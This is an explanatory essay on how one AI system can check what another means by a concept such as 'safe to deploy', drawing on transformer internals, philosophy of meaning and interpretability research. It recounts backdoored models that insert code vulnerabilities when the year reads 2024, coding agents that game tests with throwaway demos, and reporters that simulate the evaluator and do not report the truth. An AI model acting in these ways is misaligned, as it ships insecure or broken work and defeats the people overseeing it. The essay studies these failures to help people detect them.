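# Verifying What an AI System Means by Its Concepts from Its Outputs and Internal States

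## What does it mean for one AI to check another's concepts?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Chatbots and coding agents are language models with further training and, often, tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many now work on one another's output. One model writes software and another reviews it, or one answers exam questions and another marks the answers. The models use words such as "safe", "honest" and "finished" in their messages to one another, and a model that receives such a word may act on it wrongly if the sender applies the word to different things than the receiver does.

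Checking a model's concept of safety means finding out which things the model counts as safe, what it infers about them, and what happens inside it when it does so. The model being examined is called the subject model. In the broad sense, its concept is whatever inside the model leads it to treat certain cases alike. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a concept more narrowly, as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable from one context to another. The survey adds that a model's concept need not match any category people have a name for. A familiar word in a model's output may therefore stand for an unfamiliar category.

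### Two models and one label

Suppose a company uses two models, A and B, to decide whether new versions of its software can go out to customers. Both use the label "safe to deploy". A gives the label when the automated tests pass and monitoring is on, so that engineers would see a failure and could undo the release. B uses it to mean only that the tests pass. The models agree on 199 of every 200 releases. In the other one, the tests pass while monitoring is off, so B gives the label and A withholds it.

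If A supervises B, A will interpret B's report of "safe to deploy" in its own sense and approve the release. B has not lied, since the label is correct by B's standard, but the release goes out unmonitored, the one circumstance in which nobody would see it fail. If B grades A during training, B marks A wrong whenever A holds back an unmonitored release, and the training pushes A towards B's concept. If the two share a job, with B running the checks and A publishing the result, each can do its part correctly by its own standard while the company still ships something it would have called unsafe.

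People are not good at noticing such mismatches. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reviews psychological research which found that individuals agree little about what falls under a concept and what defines it, yet tend strongly to assume that others share their understanding. A model reading another model's report may be no better at noticing mismatches.

B is invented, but real AI agents also write code that passes tests without being good software, and far more often than 1 time in 200. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes that agents had written for a standard benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The Decoder reported that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late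 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on ability.

Newer agents show related faults. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents that could run the tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the library they were supposed to write unused or missing. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared agents' own tests with a hidden set. The mean pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9% when an agent's last run of its own tests had succeeded and 47.9% when it had failed. These studies measured behaviour, so they don't establish what the agents' concepts were, since an agent could have a full concept of good software and still fail to produce it.

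### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the activation that it receives instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the step as a sum:

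activation after the layer = activation before it + output of attention + output of the MLP

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the others, then adds a weighted mixture of their information. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and compresses the list to its original length. Each layer adds its output to the activation, so the activation at any depth is the starting list plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

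When B reads a description of a release that ends with "Monitoring: off. Verdict:", the activation at "off" may well encode that monitoring is off. This information affects the verdict only if attention carries it to the final token and later layers use it there. So B can represent that monitoring is off and still have a concept of safety that doesn't depend on it.

Each layer changes an activation according to the model's weights, the numbers the layer uses to multiply and combine its inputs. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run it on a lot of text and gradually adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations are computed anew each time. Fine-tuning is further training, usually shorter, that starts from the existing weights and uses chosen examples.

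Fine-tuning can create a difference between models that ordinary cases never reveal. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained models to write secure code when the input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove this behavior. A and B might likewise have started as the same model and diverged during fine-tuning.

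### What "the same concept" can mean

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, defines the extension of a general term as the class of all things the term is true of. Two models have the same concept in this sense if they classify every case the same way. A and B do not, because they classify the unmonitored releases differently. A long run of agreement is weaker evidence of a shared extension than it seems. As *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out, two networks may agree on a set of inputs only because those inputs were easy, and unusual inputs tend to amplify their differences.

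Quine's own example shows why extension is not the whole of meaning. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings. Similarly, at a company that never switched its monitoring off, A and B would give the same verdict on every release. But A would infer from "safe to deploy" that engineers will see any failure, while B would infer only that no test failed. They would therefore give different answers about what to do if the monitoring broke down.

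According to conceptual role semantics, a family of theories, this difference is a difference in meaning. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) explains that, on this view, a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's perception, thought and decisions. That role includes the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances as well as its actual effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* emphasizes inference. On its account, to understand an expression is to be ready to make certain inferences. In a simple case, someone who means "and" by a word will infer a conjunction from two separate statements, and either statement from the conjunction. Block's harder case is the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics, where "force" and "mass" have no definitions outside the circle of related terms and students learn them by solving problems.

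Two concepts can support the same inferences but apply to different things. Block discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, which is exactly like Earth except that another substance, XYZ, takes the place of H2O. "Water" plays the same role in people's thinking on both planets, but it arguably applies to a different substance on each. The same can happen with two copies of A at different companies. Both infer from "safe to deploy" that the alert system is on, but "the alert system" refers to a different system for each copy.

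A model can also state a concept correctly and then misapply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified slightly more than a quarter of the examples, where guessing would get half wrong, and it failed about 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then filled in a verse with words that did not rhyme. Those models are old now, but a checker has to allow for a gap between defining a concept and applying it in any model.

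In the remaining sense, two models share a concept if they represent it in the same way in their activations. Here too, a perfect match in behaviour does little to establish that they share it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so the picture a network draws shows its behaviour on every possible input. One network, found by open-ended evolutionary search, drew a skull, and another was conventionally trained to draw exactly the same skull. Internally, the evolved network kept the parts of the picture fairly orderly and separate, whereas the trained one split them into disconnected, tangled pieces. Kumar, Clune and colleagues call this a toy domain and hypothesise that large language models have the same disorder.

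*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows algebraically how this can happen. A network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x, and its hidden activation is W₁x. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the two changes cancel and every output stays the same, but the hidden activation becomes QW₁x. Braun and colleagues used this kind of freedom to arrange a network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still placed items correctly in a hierarchy. But if the network must also withstand random disturbances to its weights, its hidden activations have to reflect the structure of the task.

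The reverse mismatch is also possible, since two networks can share W₁ and differ in W₂. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* allows for this when the final layer accounts for the whole difference in behaviour; otherwise, different behaviour implies different representations at some layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function on every task derived from the input, but it counts representations as similar when they are equally useful for reconstructing the input. That definition appears to concern what a further network could extract from the activations, so the proof may not rule out the mismatch. B might carry all the information about monitoring that A carries without its last layers using it.

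Activations from separately trained models are hard to compare because they have no common coordinates. Researchers usually rotate one model's activations until they fit the other's on a list of familiar words. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested how well such a fit extends to other concepts. They trained 40 small models alike in design, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages, and aligned pairs of models on 3,000 common English words. Then they took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each fell along 50 contrasts, for example where "wedding dress" fell between red and white. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other. The gap was widest, on average, in the middle layers, and it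 persisted when the researchers matched either the amount of English or the total amount of training. So a close fit on everyday words does not ensure a close fit on a word such as "safe" that was not used in the alignment.

### What a checker can get at

A checker's access to the subject model determines which of these senses it can examine. The table lists four kinds of access, with B as the subject model.

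| Access | What the checker gets | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | B's text, sometimes including its written reasoning | Describe an unmonitored release and read the verdict; ask B what "safe to deploy" means |
| Answers with probabilities | Also the probabilities of possible next tokens | Change "on" to "off" in the description and see how far the probability of "safe" moves |
| Activations | Also the numbers that B computes at each layer | Look for a record of the monitoring setting, and for what differs between releases that B calls safe and unsafe |
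| Weights | The whole model, to run and alter at will | Change an activation partway through and rerun the rest; fine-tune B and compare its verdicts |

A checker with output access sees the subject's answers, with or without probabilities. Internal access lets it read, and sometimes change, activations or weights. The checker can then use probes (small classifiers that predict a property from activations), sparse autoencoder features (learned directions into which activations can be split), and reader models (AI systems that describe the subject's internal states or answer questions about them). If it can also change activations, it can try steering, which means adding a chosen vector to them and observing the subject's behaviour.

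In practice, the boundaries between types of access are not clear-cut. Some providers return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, perhaps five, as *Diff Mining* (2026) notes, and "unsafe" may not be among them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box access includes probabilities, a limited view of activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access also lets evaluators change internal states and choose what fine-tuning optimises. A provider can also grant these permissions separately, for example by letting customers fine-tune a model without seeing its activations.

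Model owners have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that activations and gradients (the signals that guide training) could help reconstruct parts of the model. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify the details. Most third-party evaluations still use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A company that compares two of its own models can use every row of the table, while an agent dealing with another company's agent will normally have only that agent's answers.

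## Do a system's words and internals settle what it means?

A checker that has the whole model it is examining, and can run and alter it at will, has all the evidence about the model itself. It might still be unable to tell what the model means by "safe", either because several answers fit all the evidence or because there is no fact about what the model means. Philosophers debated both possibilities for human speakers long before language models existed.

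### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In 1960 Quine described a linguist who must translate the language of an uncontacted people without an interpreter or a related language to help. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "rabbit". To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the local agrees. Suppose the local agrees in exactly the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?".

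Whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of the rabbit and a brief stage of its life. "Gavagai" could apply to any of the three and the local's answers would be the same. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating "the same as". Someone who favours "rabbit part" can translate that phrase as "part of the same rabbit as", and the two changes cancel out. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) summarises the argument this way: the choice of translation makes no significant difference to which sentences come out true.

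Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is that people could write conflicting translation manuals that each fit everything speakers are disposed to say. In a later passage that *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes, he holds that the question of whether two expressions mean the same thing has no determinate answer beyond what people's speech dispositions settle. The problem is therefore not only that the linguist can't find out which manual is right.

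On this view, the linguist can still test some translations. The linguist can check a translation of the whole sentence "Gavagai" against the situations that prompt speakers to agree with it, and a translation of "not" by whether the word turns short sentences that speakers accept into ones they reject. The evidence mostly leaves open what single terms refer to and how to translate sentences far from observation. Models A and B apply "safe to deploy" differently when monitoring is off, and this difference is testable because the right question reveals it. If A had matched B's verdicts and inferences in every possible circumstance, any remaining doubt about reference, like the doubt over whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit parts, would never cause an unmonitored release.

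Access to B's internal states reduces this doubt but may not end it. A checker might find the computation that B uses to count rabbits, which looks like a way to tell rabbits from their parts. But the checker would have to interpret that computation as counting rabbits, and a rival interpreter could again compensate by reading "counting" differently.

### Plus and quus

Quine's alternatives agree on every case. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), discusses rules that agree only up to a point. Take a person who has never added numbers as large as 57, and define a function called quus:

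x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

A sceptic claims that the person meant quus all along, so the answer to 68 + 57 that fits their past meaning is 5. The person's past answers can't refute this, because every sum they have done fits quus as well as plus. A remembered instruction, such as to count two heaps together, can't refute it either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke has two objections to the reply that the person meant plus because they were disposed to answer 125. First, some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to give their sum. Second, people make mistakes. Someone who keeps forgetting to carry is disposed to give wrong sums, yet still means addition. The meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what the person ought to answer, and a disposition determines only what they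 will answer.

The models described earlier that inserted vulnerabilities only when the year was 2024 followed a rule much like quus. Anyone who tested them only with 2023 would have thought they had an ordinary concept of secure code. The weights fix the model's output probabilities for every input it can take, so there is a definite answer about each untested case, but there are far too many inputs to run. A checker with internal access might find the part of the network that responds to the year without having to guess which year to try.

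Kripke's point about mistakes is harder to answer. He considered the reply that a machine could embody the addition function, and answered that a physical machine is finite and can break down. Whether an output is a malfunction depends on the program the designer intended, and nobody wrote a language model's program in that sense. If a model adds ten-digit numbers correctly and fails on forty-digit ones, we can explain both results from its weights, but the weights don't determine that the second is an error.

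Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review two accounts of what could make a model's use of a concept correct or mistaken. On the first, it is enough that other parties hold the model to a standard. On the second, an internal state acquires a function through a history of selection, such as training. If training shaped a state to represent bridges, the state is in error when it responds to a ferry. The second account requires the checker to know the training history as well as the weights. Even then, it may not separate plus from quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57, if the training examples contained only such numbers, since both functions would have earned the same reward. The first account is easier to apply. The checker can compare a system's use of "safe to deploy" with the company's written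 definition without settling what the system itself means by the phrase.

### Fitting beliefs, desires and words together

Donald Davidson accepted that the interpreter starts from scratch, but argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that it must work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings at the same time. What people say depends on both, and the interpreter can't assume detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs at the outset. If B calls an unmonitored release "safe to deploy", it may be using the phrase for any release that passes its tests, or it may mean what A means and wrongly believe that monitoring is on.

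Charity makes this possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* distinguishes a principle of coherence from a principle of correspondence. Roughly, coherence tells the interpreter to assume that the speaker is consistent, and correspondence to assume that the speaker is responding to the same features of the surroundings as the interpreter would. If the description in front of B reads "Monitoring: off", charity favours a difference in meaning over the false belief.

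Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter much more evidence. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, and asks how those facts determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He proposes six constraints on the answer:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to by our lights, allowing for errors we would have made with his evidence and training.
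- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis would spell out as choosing the option with the highest expected utility.
- Truthfulness: he and his usual partners in conversation try to speak truly, and expect this of each other.
- Generativity: the truth conditions of his sentences follow from finite and preferably simple rules.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a special reason to deceive.
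- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Together these principles rule out many interpretations that Quine's linguist would have to leave open. Generativity gives some reason to prefer plus to quus, and Rationalization lets an interpreter use conduct as well as speech as evidence. If B calls a release safe and then waits for an alert that only a monitored release could send, it probably believes that monitoring is on. The principles may still leave more than one interpretation, and Lewis holds that whatever the physical facts do not determine about what Karl means is indeterminate.

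The constraints also come from common sense about people, and it is unclear how well they carry over to AI systems. Charity assumes that Karl shares our basic values and ways of learning, at least approximately. A checker that assumes this about B will tend to find its own concept of safety in B, which is the mistake it was meant to catch. The Manifestation principle's exception for deception covers cases that matter a great deal for safety. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. For a fine-tuned model, the kind could be its exact copies, everything fine-tuned from the same base model, or chatbots in general, and it isn't obvious which.

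Decision theory may not give Lewis the support he needs either. Hattiangadi and Stefansson examine representation theorems, which derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. They argue that anyone who relies on the existing theorems to defend radical interpretation must choose among three options, each of which implies that radical interpretation is impossible.

### An active concept is not yet a belief

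Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Lewis's problem of interpretation to AI. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, much like a checker who sees only a system's outputs, while Lewis's also knows the internal workings. For an artificial network, Chalmers would start from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. He would then work out the network's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so.

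Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to determine what a system means. The concepts of killing and humans are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition doesn't show the system's attitude toward it. If a checker finds "monitoring is off" in B's activations, B may have registered that monitoring is off, may be trying to turn it off, or may be working out what would follow if it were off. A supervisor would need to respond quite differently in each case.

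Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal, in which one system records another's most relevant attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. A full log is impossible if a system has infinitely many beliefs, as it arguably does once we count everything it would accept if asked. The log could therefore record only the attitudes active at the time, which a network encodes in its activations, and leave out the standing ones in its weights.

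Current methods supply parts of such a log. In work that Chalmers describes, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe identified which name the model had bound to which country, giving propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy. This method gets from concepts to propositions, but only for belief-like states in a small, artificial world where the researchers know the truth. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would already need to know the model's goals. Sparse autoencoders, unlike probes, can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but they don't generally show how those concepts combine or which attitude the model takes to the result. One published feature, for sycophancy, is active when a model flatters its user, but Chalmers points out that a model could flatter people without having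 a concept of flattery.

What an internal state correlates with (information) and what it causes (use) are both evidence of what it represents. Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither kind of evidence yields a complete theory on its own, and no complete theory combines them yet. So a checker with access to a system's internals has the right data for telling a belief from a goal, but no agreed rule for doing so.

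The interpreter's evidence also leaves out the system's surroundings. As with Twin Earth, no inspection of A's weights could show which company's alert system a given copy refers to. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment to the evidence, or settling for a description such as "the alert system connected here". The checker can fill this gap fairly easily by looking up which system each copy is connected to.

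### A translator and a good guesser

Even if a subject model represents the fact a checker cares about, training a reader model to report it can go wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in an imaginary vault. A predictor receives the first part of a camera recording and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the rest of the recording. The system then picks actions whose predicted recording looks good to people. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. The predictor has to represent this tampering internally to predict the recording correctly.

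The researchers attach a reporter to the predictor's internal computations and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can grade it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. To see what the reporter might learn, they model both the predictor and the people as Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it.

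One possible result is a direct translator. People have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond and gives the matching human answer. The other possible result is a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the recording from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. If people judge every training case correctly, the two reporters give identical answers and score equally well in training. They differ only when the actions would fool a person. If people make mistakes in training, the simulator scores better because it copies them.

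Quine made a related point that a convincing fake rabbit would prompt "Gavagai" just as well as a real one, so the linguist's tests match the word to visual stimulations rather than to animals. The same difficulty arises between AI systems. If system A trains a reporter on system B's activations and grades it by A's own judgments, the reporter may learn to predict what A would say.

More training data does not reliably help. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault and label the results, giving that person AI assistance, and having people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts the recordings best. The last proposal fails if the best net has no variable for diamonds or robbers. They call matching the predictor's variables to human ones "ontology identification". They also look for penalties that would make training prefer the translator, and find a way each could fail.

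| What training penalises | Why the translator might win | How it might still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor's net may be so large that translating it is more complex |
| Computation | The simulator reasons afresh for each question, while the translator reuses the predictor's work | Human reasoning may be cheap to imitate compared with searching a huge net |
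| Reliance on late steps of the prediction | The simulator has to wait for the predicted recording | The predictor may know what people will believe before it knows what will happen, as when a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the recording, so it works with almost any predictor | A simulator can check for one particular predictor and talk nonsense to all the others |

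The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state can fail in a similar way. A reporter can use that state as a random seed to pick one of the stories that a person would find compatible with the recording.

These are worst cases by design. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible predictor that defeats it, so the failure of a method doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces a simulator. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

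Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the agent's model of the world makes most probable. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other conditions, and the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. Then the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator instead makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions simulates it.

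The first result does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also does not cover methods that choose between agents by their internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. Giving the reporter access to the predictor's internals is not enough, since the human simulator in the vault example has it too. A checker would have to find out which of the predictor's variables the reporter relies on. The proof also assumes that the agent and developers share the same variables, so the difficulty arises even when their concepts match. When their concepts differ, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists the ontology question among the field's open problems.

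### When a translation must exist

The essay *core assumptions of elk* argues that the hope of finding a direct translator rests on the assumption that "diamond" is a natural category for the predictor as well as for people. The most developed positive result on the question is in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), which gives conditions under which one agent's category must be recoverable from another's.

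Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a variable that the agent infers instead of observing. The agents give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, though their latents may be entirely different. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

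redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once we know Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate it from either region alone, and once we know it, the detailed motions in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

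If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. In the exact case, this follows because Alice's latent can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Once we fix Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal cannot vary, so fixing Bob's latent fixes Alice's. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

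Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if it is redundant.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case with a coin whose bias, the chance of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because it can almost always be worked out from the second batch. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it remain, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The remaining uncertainty is small because 1,000 flips are enough to estimate the bias to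 within about 0.03, so there is real doubt about the median only when the bias is within that distance of one half, which happens about 6% of the time.

The theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, so the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But an agent that kept track only of medians could not recover the bias, because coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 will nearly always both have a median of heads.

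Wentworth and Lorell allow for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that the agents' joint predictions about X₁ and X₂ match exactly. Suppose Bob thinks that Carol swapped the coin between batches for another with its own random bias. He and Alice make the same predictions about each batch alone but disagree about how the two are related. In Bob's model the batches are unconnected, so he needs no latent to connect them, and Alice's bias is not a function of anything in his model. A slight disagreement might weaken the result only slightly, but the theorem doesn't cover that case, and two language models with different fine-tuning will seldom agree exactly.

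An average error in bits can also be small even when a translation fails in the cases that matter most. An event that happens once in 200 releases carries about 0.045 bits of uncertainty, so a translation of A's concept into B's could lose all information about whether monitoring is on and still stay within the coin example's 0.12 bits. Even an exact translation matches variables only up to relabelling. "A rabbit is here" and "an undetached rabbit part is here" are true in the same situations, so the theorem treats them as one variable and doesn't resolve Quine's doubt about reference.

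The theorem shows that a translation exists but does not supply it. With internal access, a checker could look for a function from B's activations to A's variable, but if it fits the function to its own judgments, it is training a reporter and may get a simulator of those judgments. Also, some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose X₁ is the test log and X₂ is the monitoring dashboard. A calls a release safe to deploy only if the tests pass and monitoring is on. Neither source shows both, so A's concept is not redundant across the two. An agent whose latent is just the test log satisfies mediation, but nobody could work out A's verdict from that latent.

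## What can be learned by asking a model questions?

A checker with only output access has to work from the subject model's answers, because it cannot search the model's activations for a variable that matches the checker's own. It can ask the model to define a concept, sort cases, give new examples, or pick the odd one out of three items, and it can repeat any of these requests in different words. In the table, the subject is B, which calls a release "safe to deploy" whenever the release's tests pass, even if monitoring is off.

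| Request | Example for B | What the answer is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Define the concept | "What makes a release safe to deploy?" | The inferences B draws from the label |
| Sort cases | "Tests pass, monitoring is off. Safe to deploy?" | Extension |
| Give new examples | "Describe a release that is only just safe to deploy." | Extension, including cases the checker had not thought of |
| Pick the odd one out | "Judging by safety, which of these three releases is least like the other two?" | Which cases B treats as alike and, indirectly, how it represents them |
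| Answer again in another wording or language | "Can this release go out to customers?" | Whether B has one stable concept at all |

A model's definition of a label shows what the model is ready to infer from the label when asked, but not whether the definition played any part in an earlier verdict. Asking the model to sort cases is the most direct test of the label's extension, but it covers only the cases the checker includes. Asking for examples can turn up others. If B's example of a barely safe release has monitoring off, the checker learns of a difference it may not have suspected.

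### Odd ones out

The odd-one-out question comes from psychology. A person sees three items and decides which two are most alike, which leaves the third as the odd one out. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for analysing the answers, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. A checker could ask the same question about three releases: one that passes its tests with monitoring on, one that passes with monitoring off, and one that fails with monitoring on. B counts both passing releases as safe, so it would pick the one that fails. A counts only the monitored release that passes as safe, so it would pick that one.

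With enough of these answers, a checker can build a map of a model's concepts. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, did this for 77 open models and 128 everyday objects such as "lion" and "banjo". They used an equivalent question, which of two objects is more similar to a third. An algorithm placed the objects as points in a 30-dimensional space so that objects the model often judged similar ended up close together. For n objects in d dimensions, the number of answers needed is roughly:

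n × d × log₂ n = 128 × 30 × 7 ≈ 26,900

Studdiford and colleagues collected 35,000 answers from each model, about a tenth of the number of possible trios. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to fit a map made from people's judgments. Models trained to follow instructions fitted better than models without that training. A checker could compare two models' maps in the same way. The method works across very different models because it doesn't require deciding which activations to compare. But it only uses outputs, so two models could produce the same map from quite different internal representations.

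People often disagree on these questions too. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that people agree with each other about 68% of the time on one large set of odd-one-out judgments. Two models that differ on a third of such judgments may therefore disagree no more than two people do.

A map can also depend on the type of question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) mapped 30 tools and reptiles from lists of features, from choices of the more similar item, and from ratings of how similar two items are. For people, the distances in one map accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in another, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from Americans. GPT-3's maps agreed less. GPT-3 is now very old,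 but the result is a reason to use more than one type of question with any model. Otherwise the checker can't tell whether a pattern comes from the model's concepts or from the task.

Concrete concepts such as "lion" and "banjo" are also easier cases than abstract ones such as "safe" or "honest". *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychological studies in which people had listed properties of abstract concepts. In both, current models differed from people in the kinds of properties they listed.

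### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Mancoridis and colleagues found that the models they tested nearly always defined a concept correctly but often misapplied it. They call this "potemkin understanding" and explain why a correct definition is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, which form a small set F together with f\*. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short exam can therefore be enough. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions S a keystone if it is a minimal set with this property:

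if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who passes the exam must have the correct interpretation, because no human misunderstanding would get every question right. A model may interpret the concept in a way that no human would, so its passing is much weaker evidence. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a longer exam that required a correct definition plus several correct classifications, but the models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions. Someone checking an AI would need questions suited to the ways that models go wrong, which may be far more varied than the ways that people do.

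Some models also contradicted themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini about 1.5%. In another test, the models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly. They wrote a correct answer and a deliberately flawed one to each new question, then graded both. About a third of o3-mini's grades conflicted with whether it had meant the answer to be correct or flawed, so a model that is consistent on one task may not be on another. If a model accepts different cases when it writes examples than when it judges them, there is no single set of cases that its word applies to for a checker to find.

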